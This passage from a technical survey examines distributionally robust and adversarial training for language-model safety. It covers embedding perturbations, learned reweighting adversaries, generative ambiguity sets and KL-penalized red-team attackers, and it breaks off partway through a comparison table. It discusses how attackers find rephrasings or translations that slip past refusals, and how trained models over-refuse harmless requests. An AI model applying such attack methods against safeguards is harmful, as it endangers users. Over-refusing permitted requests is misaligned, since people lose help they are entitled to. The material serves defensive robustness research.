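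A cost based on meaning handles all three changes correctly by construction, but a person or another language model has to judge meaning, and the judge's mistakes would leave out prompts that belong in the ball. If paraphrases have zero cost, even a radius of zero lets the adversary replace every prompt with its worst paraphrase in any language. The inner maximization then becomes a search over every way to phrase a request, which is close to what an attacker does when it has to keep the meaning of a seed prompt. The set can't be made smaller without giving rewording a positive cost too.

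Distance measures that are easy to compute put the wrong texts close together, and using one that suits the purpose leads back to red-teaming.

### Moving every prompt a fixed distance

Adversarial training for images usually works with a simpler set. In place of a shared budget, each input may move at most a distance ε, and the model trains on the average of the worst losses:

min over θ of E_p[max over c(x, x′) ≤ ε of ℓ(x′, θ)].

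This is also DRO, with an ambiguity set that contains every distribution a transport plan can produce without moving any probability further than ε. The set lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius ε, because if no probability moves further than ε, the average distance moved is also at most ε.

In the four-type example, a limit of 1 per prompt lets borderline prompts become known attacks and known attacks become rephrasings. Ordinary prompts can't move, since their nearest neighbour is 2 away. The worst-case loss is again 0.072. An average budget of 1 would raise it to 0.279, because the adversary could leave most ordinary prompts in place and move about a fifth of the whole distribution from ordinary prompts to the rephrasing.

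*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) applies the fixed-distance version to language models. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training adds a vector δ_i of length at most ε to each token's embedding. The corresponding transport cost between two inputs is the largest distance that any token's embedding moves, and it is infinite if the inputs have different numbers of tokens.

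For each harmful request, the procedure takes ten gradient steps to find perturbations that make a given harmful answer more likely. It then trains the model to make that answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while a separate loss on ordinary conversations preserves usefulness. The search objective isn't exactly the training loss, and ten steps may not reach the maximum, so the procedure has no certificate of the kind Sinha and colleagues prove.

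Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that their method needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searched for adversarial text during training.

### Why a perturbed embedding need not be text

A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, but the ball around a token's embedding contains infinitely many points, so nearly all of them match no token. The model can process these points, but nobody can type them into a chat window. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can feed them in directly.

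A ball might contain no token except the one at its centre. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is at least 14 times the radius. Some pairs of tokens are surely closer, but a ball around "do" might still exclude even "did". A ball around a prompt certainly excludes a polite version of it with extra words, because the number of tokens can't change.

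Experiments must therefore show whether training in such a ball protects against real text, and the first results were good. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 training and 10% after continuous adversarial training. A variant that trains on preferences stopped every attack in the main evaluation of Phi-3-Mini. The perturbations seem to be responsible, since the same fine-tuning without them gave no gain on Gemma. However, these tests used only 40 harmful requests, and the rewriting attack still succeeded often against two of the other models.

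Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under an attack that searches for text. They suggest the first could substitute for the second, since it takes less compute to measure. The reported p-value, 0.0075, is what a standard two-sided test gives for a correlation that high across just four models, so the correlation is weak evidence about models trained in other ways.

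In their own checks, they also found a failure that the ball can't represent. The models tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, the style of the training data, and to answer the same requests phrased politely, whether or not the requests were harmful. R2D2, for instance, refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The models had partly learned to recognize how a request was phrased instead of whether its purpose was harmful.

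Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models can resist an elaborate optimized attack yet answer the same request when it is translated or put in the past tense. They attribute this more to the small, fixed set of training prompts at the centres of the balls than to a weak search inside each ball, and their method generates new prompts before perturbing them. The definition of the ball supports this explanation, since a translation usually changes every token, and often the number of tokens, so a small ball around the English prompt does not contain it.

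In their own training, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues set ε to infinity and limit the perturbation only by the number of gradient steps. They don't have to tune a radius, but the ambiguity set no longer has a stated boundary. How far an embedding moves depends on the step size, the number of steps and the current gradients. Researchers have to infer what the training covered from how the search behaved, much as they would with a trained attacker.

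Developers can also combine the two kinds of set. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) first perturb the embeddings and then let a KL adversary reweight the perturbed examples. On Mistral-7B, adding reweighting to the preference-based variant lowered the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that produce the prohibited behaviour) from 44.1% to 20.6%, averaged over four kinds of attack. On Llama-3-8B, one version reached a 0% attack success rate but scored only 65% on a test of 40 harmless queries.

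### Wasserstein sets in preference training

Wasserstein sets are also used in language model alignment, mostly to handle changes in what people prefer. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the preferences in the training data form the nominal distribution and the ball contains shifted versions of that distribution. Xu and colleagues, whose KL method reweights preference pairs, also propose a Wasserstein version of DPO.

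On paper, the adversary can move the prompt, either answer or the preference label, so the ball contains changed prompts as well as changed preferences. The practical algorithm is narrower. It uses an approximation for small radii, in which the worst-case loss is roughly

average loss + ρ √(average squared length of the loss gradient).

This is because moving a data point a short distance d raises its loss by at most about d times the length of the gradient there. If the root-mean-square move is at most ρ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average increase to the second term. The adversary reaches that limit by moving points furthest where the loss is steepest. Training with this term therefore penalizes a model whose loss changes quickly around the data.

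Tokens are whole numbers, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient at the embeddings of the input text. The preference label has no embedding, so the penalty can't represent a person who prefers the other answer. The theory lets both prompts and preferences move, but the implementation guards only against small movements of the embedded text. Xu and colleagues also drop the square root to make training on several machines more stable. They argue that the result is an upper bound on the original penalty, but this is true only when the average squared gradient is at least 1.

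The experiments nevertheless test changes in preference. In one, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. Ordinary DPO got worse as the shift grew, while the Wasserstein and KL versions stayed fairly stable. Although the adversary never changes a label, a model whose loss is flatter around its data may fit the training preferences less closely, which would help after such a shift.

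Neither version scored higher in every comparison on general benchmarks. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the best Wasserstein run scored slightly higher than the best KL run in mathematics (0.09 against 0.08) but lower on instruction following (0.52 against 0.56). With a 3-billion-parameter model, the KL version was clearly ahead. Instruction-following scores were 0.55 for ordinary DPO, 0.62 for the Wasserstein version and 0.74 for the KL version, and the corresponding mathematics scores were 0.08, 0.06 and 0.19. Xu and colleagues did not run the Wasserstein version on their 8-billion-parameter model because it needs two gradient computations per update and they lacked the computing power. None of these experiments measured the effect of harmful prompts.

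## Learned adversaries: generative models and likelihood ratios

A Wasserstein ball needs a distance between texts, and Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, lists the lack of a standard one among the reasons shifts in language are hard to measure. A KL ball needs no distance, but its adversary weights each example separately and so concentrates on whichever examples have the highest loss. If a neural network serves as the adversary, the ambiguity set contains only the distributions that the network can represent. Examples that the network encodes similarly tend to get similar weights, which provides a rough notion of similarity that nobody has to define.

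Michel and colleagues tried this in 2021 with parametric DRO (P-DRO), in which the adversary is a language model. Their second method, ratio-based P-DRO (RP-DRO, 2022), learns the likelihood ratio directly. In both methods, a classifier takes the place of the defender, and each example x is a text or image with its label.

### P-DRO: a language model that weights real examples

P-DRO trains a classifier with parameters θ alongside an adversary with parameters ψ. The adversary gives a probability q_ψ(x) to any labelled text x. The objective is

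min over θ of max over ψ with KL(q_ψ||p) ≤ ρ of E_{q_ψ}[ℓ(x, θ)].

This is DRO over a KL ball, with the extra condition that the adversary's network can represent q. Training both models directly on this objective is unstable, so P-DRO changes it in several places.

Michel and colleagues initialize the adversary by pre-training it on Wikipedia articles and fine-tuning it on the classifier's training set. They keep a frozen copy of this initial model, q_ψ0, as an estimate of the nominal distribution p.

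The obvious next step would be to sample new texts from the adversary and train the classifier on them, as developers do with an attacker's prompts. P-DRO doesn't do this. A poor generator would produce invalid examples, and the classifier would have nothing else to learn from. Every example that the classifier trains on comes from the dataset, and the generator only supplies its weight:

E_{q_ψ}[ℓ(x, θ)] ≈ E_p[(q_ψ(x)/q_ψ0(x)) ℓ(x, θ)].

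The weight is an estimate of the likelihood ratio. Nobody knows the true p(x) of a text, so the frozen copy stands in for it. At the start of training, the adversary and its frozen copy are identical, so all the weights are 1 and the first step is the same as in ordinary training.

The generator can give probability to prompts that nobody has collected, but that probability has no effect on the classifier, as the four-type example shows. Suppose the generator has learned to put 60% of its probability on ordinary prompts, 10% on borderline prompts, 10% on the known attack style and 20% on the rephrasing. The expected loss under this distribution is 0.256. The dataset contains no rephrasings, so there are no examples to which the last 20% can give weight. If the frozen copy matches the dataset closely, the weights average 0.8 instead of 1, and the classifier trains on a weighted loss of only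 0.076.

The same gap appears in the KL constraint. If p is the dataset itself, KL(q_ψ||p) is infinite, because a language model gives some probability to texts outside any dataset. Michel and colleagues note this and define the ball around the unknown distribution that produced the data.

### The fixed temperature and the reversed KL

Keeping a neural network inside a ball of a given radius is hard because each update may push it out, and finding the nearest point of the ball is itself a difficult optimization problem. P-DRO therefore fixes a temperature τ and penalizes divergence. If the frozen copy is accurate, the best response to the classifier is the exponential tilt q_τ, and maximizing the penalized loss over ψ is the same as minimizing KL(q_ψ||q_τ).

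Minimizing this divergence directly means sampling texts from the generator and adjusting its probabilities according to their losses, which gives very noisy gradients. It also requires the unknown p(x). P-DRO swaps the two distributions and minimizes KL(q_τ||q_ψ), with the target first and the adversary second. Apart from a constant, this equals

−E_p[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ) log q_ψ(x)] / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ), which P-DRO estimates from recent batches. Every term now involves a real example. In effect, the generator goes through ordinary language-model training on the dataset, except that examples with a high loss count for more.

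The swap matters when the generator can't match the tilt exactly. KL(q_ψ||q_τ) penalizes the generator for putting probability where the tilt has little, so a generator can score fairly well by covering one cluster of high-loss examples and ignoring the others. KL(q_τ||q_ψ) penalizes it for missing any region that the tilt covers, so it has to spread its probability more widely. Michel and colleagues accept that the swap is a crude approximation. The generator is no longer trained to find the distribution in its family with the highest penalized loss, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

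They tested the change on a toy problem simple enough to train in several ways. The data are 10,000 points in the plane from two groups, one fifty times larger than the other, and the model is a linear classifier that can't fit both groups. The adversary is a bell-shaped distribution whose centre can move.

| Training method | Accuracy on the worse group | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
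| Ordinary training | 49.8% | 0.1 |
| Adversary without a constraint | 49.9% | 0.1 |
| Adversary with a KL constraint | 58.4% | 9.3 |
| Fixed temperature and reversed KL | 64.3% | 1.3 |

Without a constraint, training diverged every time. The KL constraint alone helped on average, but the results varied widely between runs. The last row both reverses the KL and fixes the temperature, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

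### Choosing a model with saved adversaries

Developers usually stop training when the average validation loss stops falling. This is a bad rule for a robust model, because the checkpoint with the lowest average loss may perform poorly on a small group. P-DRO instead saves the adversary at regular intervals, computes each classifier's weighted validation loss against every saved adversary, and keeps the classifier whose highest loss is lowest.

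The fixed temperature doesn't guarantee that an adversary stays within any particular radius, so Michel and colleagues discard adversaries whose estimated KL divergence exceeds log 10, about 2.3 nats. An adversary that spreads all its weight evenly over a tenth of the data has this divergence, and one that spreads it evenly over a smaller fraction would be discarded.

On a sentiment task, selecting checkpoints by average validation error gave 0% accuracy on the worst group of the validation data. Selecting by saved adversaries instead raised this to 25.2%, and discarding the extreme ones raised it to 31.3%. Selecting by the true groups would have given 51.0%. The saved adversaries are only the distributions that training passed through, so the highest loss among them may be well below the highest loss in the ambiguity set.

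### RP-DRO: learning the ratio directly

P-DRO needs a generator that can compute the exact probability of an example. Such generators are slow for text, and Michel and colleagues found them prohibitively slow for images. But training uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so RP-DRO uses a network to model that ratio directly. The network maps an example x to a number f_ψ(x), and the likelihood ratio r is proportional to exp(f_ψ(x)).

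The ratios must average 1 over the data. Otherwise the adversary could raise the loss simply by giving everything more weight. Checking the whole dataset at every step would cost too much, so RP-DRO normalizes within each batch of n examples:

r_i = exp(f_ψ(x_i)) / Σ_j exp(f_ψ(x_j)).

These are shares of the batch's total weight, so they add up to 1. The adversary maximizes

Σ r_i ℓ(x_i, θ) − τ Σ r_i log r_i.

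The second sum is the KL divergence from equal weights, minus the constant log n. At each iteration, the classifier takes one gradient step to lower the weighted loss, and the adversary takes one to raise the penalized loss.

If f_ψ could take any value on each example, the best choice would be ℓ(x_i, θ)/τ plus a constant, the weights would be the exponential tilt of the batch, and RP-DRO would be a standard KL-penalized adversary. It differs because f_ψ computes its value from the text and the label, without the loss as an input, and is updated for only one step after each change in the classifier.

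Normalizing the weights within each batch works less well when batches are small. With a single example, the weight is always 1, so RP-DRO becomes ordinary training. If a neglected group makes up a small part of the data, many small batches will contain no examples from it, and the weight will go to other examples. In a test on the sentiment task, worst-group accuracy was 37.5% with batches of 4 and 44.2% with batches of 64.

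### Results on neglected groups

The sentiment task, BiasedSST, uses sentences from film reviews. Michel and colleagues added "so," to the start of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier can score well by treating "so" as a sign of a negative review, but it will fail on the positive sentences that start with it, which make up about 2.5% of the data.

FDCL18 is a set of about 100,000 tweets, each labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Each group combines a label with a variety of English, as guessed by an automatic classifier. The table gives each method's worst-group and average accuracy, in per cent, over five runs. Only the last method has access to the groups during training.

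| Training method | BiasedSST, worst group | BiasedSST, average | FDCL18, worst group | FDCL18, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2 | 95.1 | 19.6 | 81.6 |
| KL ball | 28.1 | 92.5 | 17.5 | 81.2 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 | 84.2 | 30.3 | 79.9 |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 | 86.6 | 53.5 | 76.6 |
| DRO with known groups | 67.7 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 72.4 |

On the tweets, RP-DRO loses 5 points of average accuracy but gains 34 points on the worst group, which brings it close to the method that is given the groups. Its results also vary much less than P-DRO's, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points against 10.1. On a second, smaller set of tweets, P-DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 69.1% with no loss in average accuracy.

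Part of P-DRO's advantage over the KL ball comes from checkpoint selection, because the KL ball had produced better models than the ones chosen with its own selection rule. When Michel and colleagues selected models using group labels in the validation data, ordinary training on FDCL18 rose to 34.1%, the KL ball to 43.1% and P-DRO to 47.6%. P-DRO's lead over the KL ball shrank from about 13 points to 4.5, but its average accuracy went from slightly below the KL ball's to about 5 points above it.

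The results for images are more mixed. On the bird photographs, RP-DRO reached 73.5% on the worst group, hardly better than the KL ball's 72.2%. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrity faces, it reached 55.8%, compared with the KL ball's 43.3%.

All of these tests involve shifts between subpopulations. The neglected groups are rare in the training data but present, so reweighting can find them. None of the tests used text written to defeat the finished classifier, so the results are little evidence of how such a model would perform under attack.

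### Why a smaller ambiguity set can work better

Training against the KL ball produces a worse model than training against a network's reweightings. This may seem odd, because the ball gives a stronger bound. At a given radius around the dataset, it contains every reweighting that a network could produce and many more, so its worst case is at least as high.

Mislabelled examples are a likely reason. In the invented dataset below, 2% of the prompts have a rare phrasing on which the defender really fails. Another 2% are harmless requests that the defender answers properly, but the judge mistakes the answers for harmful ones. These requests are scattered at random among the rest. The table compares two adversaries at τ = 0.1. One can weight each prompt separately. The other recognizes the rare phrasing but can't tell the misjudged requests from the remaining prompts, so it must give both the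 same ratio.

| Prompts | Share of data | Prompt loss | Weight from the free adversary | Weight from the restricted adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare phrasing | 2% | 0.60 | 4.7% | 86.1% |
| Misjudged harmless requests | 2% | 0.90 | 94.7% | 0.3% |
| All others | 96% | 0.01 | 0.6% | 13.6% |
| Expected loss | | | 0.88 | 0.52 |

The free adversary puts nearly all its weight on the judge's mistakes. The defender can lower that loss only by refusing harmless requests, and it learns very little about the rare phrasing. For the restricted adversary, the misjudged requests are part of a large group whose average loss is only 0.028, so it puts most of its weight on the failure that training can fix.

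*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) turns this into a formal method for classifiers. An f-divergence ball limits how much probability the adversary can move, but not which examples it can select. The method adds that limit by allowing only reweighting functions with a short description. It fixes a prior π over these functions before seeing the data. The adversary then chooses another distribution δ with KL(δ||π) ≤ γ and uses the average function under δ. A small γ allows a rule such as "raise the weight of photographs with water in the background", while a list of unrelated examples takes far more information to describe. In practice, the adversary is a very small network, either a single linear layer with bounded weights or one hidden layer that can carry only limited information. According to the paper's abstract, the method matches DRO with known groups on datasets that have group labels.

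Michel and colleagues tested the same explanation by adding noise to BiasedSST. They gave each training label a 0.1 probability of being replaced by a random one, which makes about 5% of the labels wrong. Average accuracy under the KL, chi-squared and CVaR balls fell by around 20 points, compared with about 5 for RP-DRO. They also found that, early in training, positive sentences starting with "so" made up 26% of the tenth of validation examples with the highest adversary weights, compared with 9% of the tenth with the highest losses. This second comparison comes from a single checkpoint, so the noise test is the better evidence.

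A weaker adversary may even help. When Michel and colleagues replaced P-DRO's generator with a smaller network that is much worse at predicting text, worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST was 43.7% instead of 35.0%. But this difference could be chance, given five runs and standard deviations of 5 and 9 points.

The size of the network may not explain all of this, because RP-DRO's adversary on BiasedSST has the same architecture as the classifier and also sees the label. A network that can learn sentiment can presumably also learn to notice when the label disagrees with the text, and so find mislabelled examples. Michel and colleagues suggest that the simultaneous updates prevent this because the adversary never has time to catch up. In a toy experiment, they let the adversary take extra steps between classifier updates. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and it fell further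 for larger adversaries.

Better inner maximization therefore produced a worse classifier. Some of this is instability, since even a linear adversary made training fail when it took 100 steps at a time. The adversaries the classifier is trained against depend on learning rates and the number of steps as well as on τ and the network. So even though RP-DRO has an explicit objective, the formula alone doesn't determine its effective ambiguity set.

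### What a restricted adversary can miss

Suppose the judge was right about the second 2% of the invented dataset, so the defender's answers really are harmful, and the prompts share no feature that the restricted adversary can recognize. None of the numbers in the table change. The adversary still gives these prompts 0.3% of the weight, less than their share of the data, and the developer sees a worst-case loss of 0.52 when a free adversary would have found 0.88.

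The adversary can't distinguish serious failures from judging errors if both look like scattered high losses. Restricting it assumes that the failures worth fixing follow a simple pattern. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* explicitly assumes that the distribution in use differs from the training data only in how common certain simple groups are. This is reasonable for backgrounds in photographs or dialects in tweets, which arise without anyone trying to fool the classifier. It is harder to defend for attacks, because attackers can keep trying until something works and have no reason to choose prompts that a small network could identify as a group.

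The CelebA results suggest that a learned adversary can miss a simple group too. DRO with known groups reached 89.2% on the worst group, so the classifier could learn it, but RP-DRO reached only 55.8%. Blond men, one of the groups on which ordinary training does badly, are only 0.85% of the training data, so about three in four batches of 32 contain none of them.

A developer can check whether the learned adversary missed real failures by auditing the final model with a different adversary. Reweighting the validation prompts freely within a chosen KL radius gives the worst case at that radius, and people can then read the prompts that receive the most weight. If most of them are judging errors, the restriction on the learned adversary was useful, but if they are real failures, the learned adversary missed them.

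### Generators that can produce new outcomes

P-DRO and RP-DRO can only reweight existing examples. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) consider this a waste of a generative model's main strength, which is producing new data. Their ambiguity set contains the distributions generated by diffusion models or variational autoencoders whose reconstruction error on the nominal data stays below a limit.

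They prove that this limit bounds KL(p||q), with the nominal distribution first, apart from terms that the adversary can't change. This direction allows q to include outcomes that p lacks, as long as q also covers p, and it puts little restriction on what those outcomes are. Moving 5% of p's probability to new outcomes gives a divergence of −log 0.95, about 0.05 nats, whether they are realistic or absurd, so any limit on absurd outcomes has to come from the generator.

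Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, published in July, also limit how far the new outcomes can be from the nominal ones. Their method is for decisions that rely on a generator's forecasts, such as how much stock to order given a set of demand scenarios. It has three parts:

- **A nominal model that only needs to produce samples.** It stays frozen, and the method never asks for its probabilities or gradients, so it can be a proprietary model behind an interface.
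- **A restricted family of generators for the adversary.** Every distribution in the ambiguity set must come from a chosen type of generator, often a copy of the nominal model with altered parameters.
- **A limit on the Sinkhorn divergence between the two sets of outputs.**

The Sinkhorn divergence is a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance. For a smoothing strength η > 0, first define the regularized transport cost

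OT_η(q, p) = min over π of {Σ π(x, x′) c(x, x′) + η KL(π||p × q)},

where π is a transport plan from p to q, and p × q is the plan that pairs outcomes independently. The extra term favours plans that spread probability over many pairs, which makes the minimum easier to compute and the result differentiable. It also means that OT_η(p, p) need not be zero, so the divergence subtracts the cost of transporting each distribution to itself:

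S_η(q, p) = OT_η(q, p) − ½ OT_η(q, q) − ½ OT_η(p, p).

With squared distance as the cost, S_η approaches the squared Wasserstein distance as η goes to zero. S_η can be estimated from samples alone, and it is finite even if the two sets of samples share no outcomes.

To find the worst case, the adversary generates a batch of outcomes and adjusts its parameters to raise the decision's loss. A penalty grows while the divergence is above the radius ρ and shrinks while it is below. The method then improves the decision on the adversary's samples, which P-DRO never does. Zhang and colleagues say that their algorithm generally finds an approximate stationary point and can't certify that this point is the worst case. Their convergence theorem, however, assumes an exact solution to the adversary's problem at every step.

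They also prove a bound that doesn't require solving that problem. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between outcomes, any adversary in the set changes the expected loss by at most L times a quantity that shrinks to zero with ρ. With M samples from each generator, the bound is L√(ρ + η log M).

In a simulated newsvendor problem with 20 products, demand sometimes jumped in a rare 10% of situations. Regret is the extra cost compared with a seller who knows the true distribution. In the rare situations, it was 22.6 for the nominal model, 26.6 for a KL ball, 18.4 for a Wasserstein ball, 15.9 for Wen and Yang's method and 9.0 for Generative DRO. Generative DRO therefore reduced regret by 60% from the nominal model, but total cost by only 2.5%. On real retail data, the cost fell by 2.2%.

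The other decision was a robot's path among pedestrians. The path was planned with SocialGAN, an existing model that can generate samples of pedestrian movements but can't compute their probabilities.

| Adversary | Collisions in 200 tasks | Near misses | Arrivals at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL ball | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Wasserstein ball | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Generative DRO | 11 | 55 | 195 |

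The Wasserstein result supports the case for restricted families. The Wasserstein adversary could move each pedestrian's path freely, including into movements that SocialGAN would not generate, and robots that planned for these often took long detours and failed to arrive. The gap in collisions between Generative DRO and the KL ball is only three tasks, and the 200 tasks come from 50 scenes. The fall in near misses is therefore the more convincing improvement.

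Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on text, where two of its requirements are harder to meet. The algorithm needs gradients that pass from the generated outcomes back to the generator, which a sequence of sampled words doesn't provide. The Sinkhorn divergence also needs a cost c(x, x′) between outcomes. Ordinary distance works well for demand figures and walking paths, but for prompts the developer again has to choose between edit distance, embeddings and a judgement of meaning.

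## The ambiguity set that a trained attacker defines

A developer can train an attacker with a KL penalty towards the reference model p_ref, which avoids having to choose a distance between texts. If the attacker solved its training problem exactly, it would also solve a standard DRO problem, and the developer could derive the ambiguity set from the training objective. Real attackers differ from this exact solution in several ways, each of which changes the set.

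### A perfectly optimized attacker

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, train an attacker to maximize E_q[ℓ(x, θ)] − τ KL(q||p_ref), with a safety classifier's score as the prompt loss. They note that the best solution is

q_τ(x) = p_ref(x) exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ) / Z,

which is the exponential tilt with p_ref in place of the dataset p. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had made the same point about fine-tuning in general. They treat p_ref as a prior, the reward as evidence, and the tilt as the posterior.

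A perfect attacker therefore samples from the worst case of KL-penalized DRO with p_ref as its centre. The penalized worst-case value is F(θ) = τ log E_{p_ref}[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ)], and its gradient is

∇F(θ) = E_{p_ref}[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ) ∇ℓ(x, θ)] / Z = E_{q_τ}[∇ℓ(x, θ)].

The right-hand side is the average gradient of the loss over the attacker's own prompts. A developer who samples prompts from the attacker and trains the defender to lower its loss on them therefore follows the gradient of F. P-DRO had to multiply each example by a likelihood ratio, which is unnecessary here because the prompts are sampled directly from the attacker.

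The equality holds only while the attacker is optimal for the current defender. For any fixed q, the penalized loss is at most F(θ), and it reaches F(θ) only if q is the current tilt. Training the defender for many steps against a frozen attacker reduces a lower bound on F, but F may stay the same or rise. Updating both models at every iteration, as Paulus and colleagues do, keeps the bound close to F only if the attacker stays close to the current tilt.

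In the four-type example, suppose the reference model generates ordinary prompts 60% of the time, borderline prompts 30%, the known attack style 7% and the rephrasing 3%. The table compares the reference model's tilt with the dataset's, both at τ = 0.1.

| | Dataset p | Tilt of p | Reference model p_ref | Tilt of p_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| Borderline | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
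| Known attack style | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.104 |
| Rephrasing absent from the data | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.891 |
| Expected loss | 0.024 | 0.466 | 0.105 | 0.864 |
| KL divergence from its own centre (nats) | 0 | 2.99 | 0 | 3.04 |
| KL divergence from p (nats) | 0 | 2.99 | infinite | infinite |

The tilt of p and the attacker's tilt of p_ref each move about 3 nats from their starting distributions, but the loss is 0.466 under the first and 0.864 under the second. The attacker's tilt puts 89% of its weight on the rephrasing, which has zero probability under p, so no KL ball around p contains it. With the defender held fixed, the attacker's tilt has the highest loss of any distribution in the KL ball of radius 3.04 around p_ref.

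### A centre made of harmful prompts

An attacker's reference model usually isn't an estimate of the true probabilities, unlike the centre of Ben-Tal and colleagues' confidence sets. Yun and colleagues make theirs by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on two published collections of harmful prompts. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same two collections.

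A distribution with a small divergence from such a p_ref resembles those collections, but this is little evidence of whether users will ever send such prompts. Ordinary requests are rare in the collections, so the objective F gives them almost no weight, and developers have to add harmless prompts separately.

A further correction is needed when the attacker rewrites a seed prompt. The penalty then applies to the distribution of prompts x given the seed s, so for each seed the best attacker samples x in proportion to p_ref(x|s) exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ). The developer still decides how often each seed appears, so the attacker can find the worst wording of each request but can't make a neglected kind of request more common. The group reweighting that Hu and colleagues tested can make a group more common but can't change the distribution within it.

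### The judge's score in place of the defender's loss

The attacker is trained on the judge's score R(x), so its tilt uses R(x) where the DRO objective has ℓ(x, θ), and the two can differ a lot. Suppose the judge misses most of the harmful answers to the rephrasing and scores them 0.10 on average instead of 0.90. At τ = 0.1, the best attacker then puts 95% of its weight on the known attack style and only 0.3% on the rephrasing, less than the reference model did. The developer sees an expected score of 0.57, and nothing in the training record shows that the model fails on the rephrasing.

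Judges also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless answers. Yun and colleagues list an ordinary medical question about the standard treatment for tetanus among their successful attacks. Their classifier flagged the answer because it treats specialized advice as a hazard. A defender trained on that prompt learns to over-refuse, and the DRO argument offers no protection, since the attacker is rewarded for finding such prompts.

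The defender's training also departs from the theory. Yun and colleagues keep only the prompts whose score passes a threshold, instruct the defender to refuse each one, and fine-tune it to imitate those refusals. The training loss is therefore the cross-entropy of the refusals, averaged over the filtered prompts. Making refusals more likely usually makes harmful answers less likely, so the training probably moves in a similar direction to ∇F, but it need not stop at the same point.

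### What training finds

The tilt of p_ref may not be a distribution that the attacker's network can represent, as Korbak and colleagues point out. Training then looks for the nearest one it can find. By the same calculation that gives the tilt, an attacker q falls short of the best penalized loss by

τ KL(q||q_τ).

In the example, an attacker that ignores all but one kind of failure loses very little reward. The tilt has the maximum penalized loss, 0.561. An attacker that writes only rephrasings has a penalized loss of 0.90 − 0.1 × log(1/0.03) = 0.549, about 98% of the maximum. Training on this reward therefore does little to push the attacker toward the prompts that make up the other 11% of the tilt.

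*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that low temperatures make this worse when the network can't reach its target. As τ falls, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference model, so training favours narrow distributions that score well. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a related pattern in reinforcement learning on language models. Raising the penalty caused a sharp drop in KL(q||p_ref), the divergence used in the objective, but the reverse divergence, KL(p_ref||q), fell much more slowly. This indicates that the trained model had stopped producing some of what the reference model produces. A small KL(q||p_ref) therefore doesn't show that an attacker still writes every kind of prompt its reference model does.

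Chance also affects which attacker training produces. Yun and colleagues trained one baseline attacker with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, plus a bonus for novel prompts. Over three runs, an untrained Gemma model resisted 33.3% of the attacker's prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. Figures like these arise when the defender resists nearly all the prompts from one run and almost none from the other two, so the same objective, network and budget produced two very effective attackers and one useless one.

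### Novelty bonuses and validity filters

Developers often add terms to the attacker's reward to get more varied or more readable prompts. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines the judge's score with a measure of how much a prompt's topic differs from those of other prompts, using the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low whenever either score is low. For example, a prompt on which the defender fails nine times in ten, but whose topic scores only 0.1 for novelty, would get a combined score of 0.18. A prompt that scores 0.3 on both measures would get 0.30, so the attacker gets a higher reward for the prompt on which the defender fails less often.

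Further terms reward answers that stay close to the harmless prompt from which the attacker started, text that a classifier labels as meaningful, and tokens the attacker has rarely used. These terms may well produce a better collection of prompts, but they also mean that the attacker no longer maximizes the defender's expected loss. Because novelty depends on what the attacker wrote earlier, the reward for a prompt changes during training even if the defender doesn't, so the attacker has no single tilt to approach.

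A validity filter changes the set more cleanly. Kwon and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the k tokens in a prompt to which the reference model assigns the lowest probabilities, and give the prompt zero reward if the average is below a threshold. Every distribution in the resulting set puts its weight on prompts that pass. The filter removes gibberish, but it can also remove a real attack in an unusual dialect or an invented code if the reference model assigns its tokens low enough probabilities.

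### Four candidate sets

"The attacker's ambiguity set" could mean at least four things. To compare them, suppose a developer has trained two attackers in the four-type example. One writes only prompts in the known attack style, which gives a loss of 0.60. The other splits its prompts evenly between that style and borderline prompts, which gives a loss of 0.35.

| Candidate set | Question it answers | Worst-case loss in the example |
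|---|---|---|
| Every distribution the network can represent | How much harm could any attacker with this network do? | 0.90 |
| The KL-penalized set around p_ref | How high can the loss go if each nat away from p_ref costs τ? | 0.864, at 3.04 nats |
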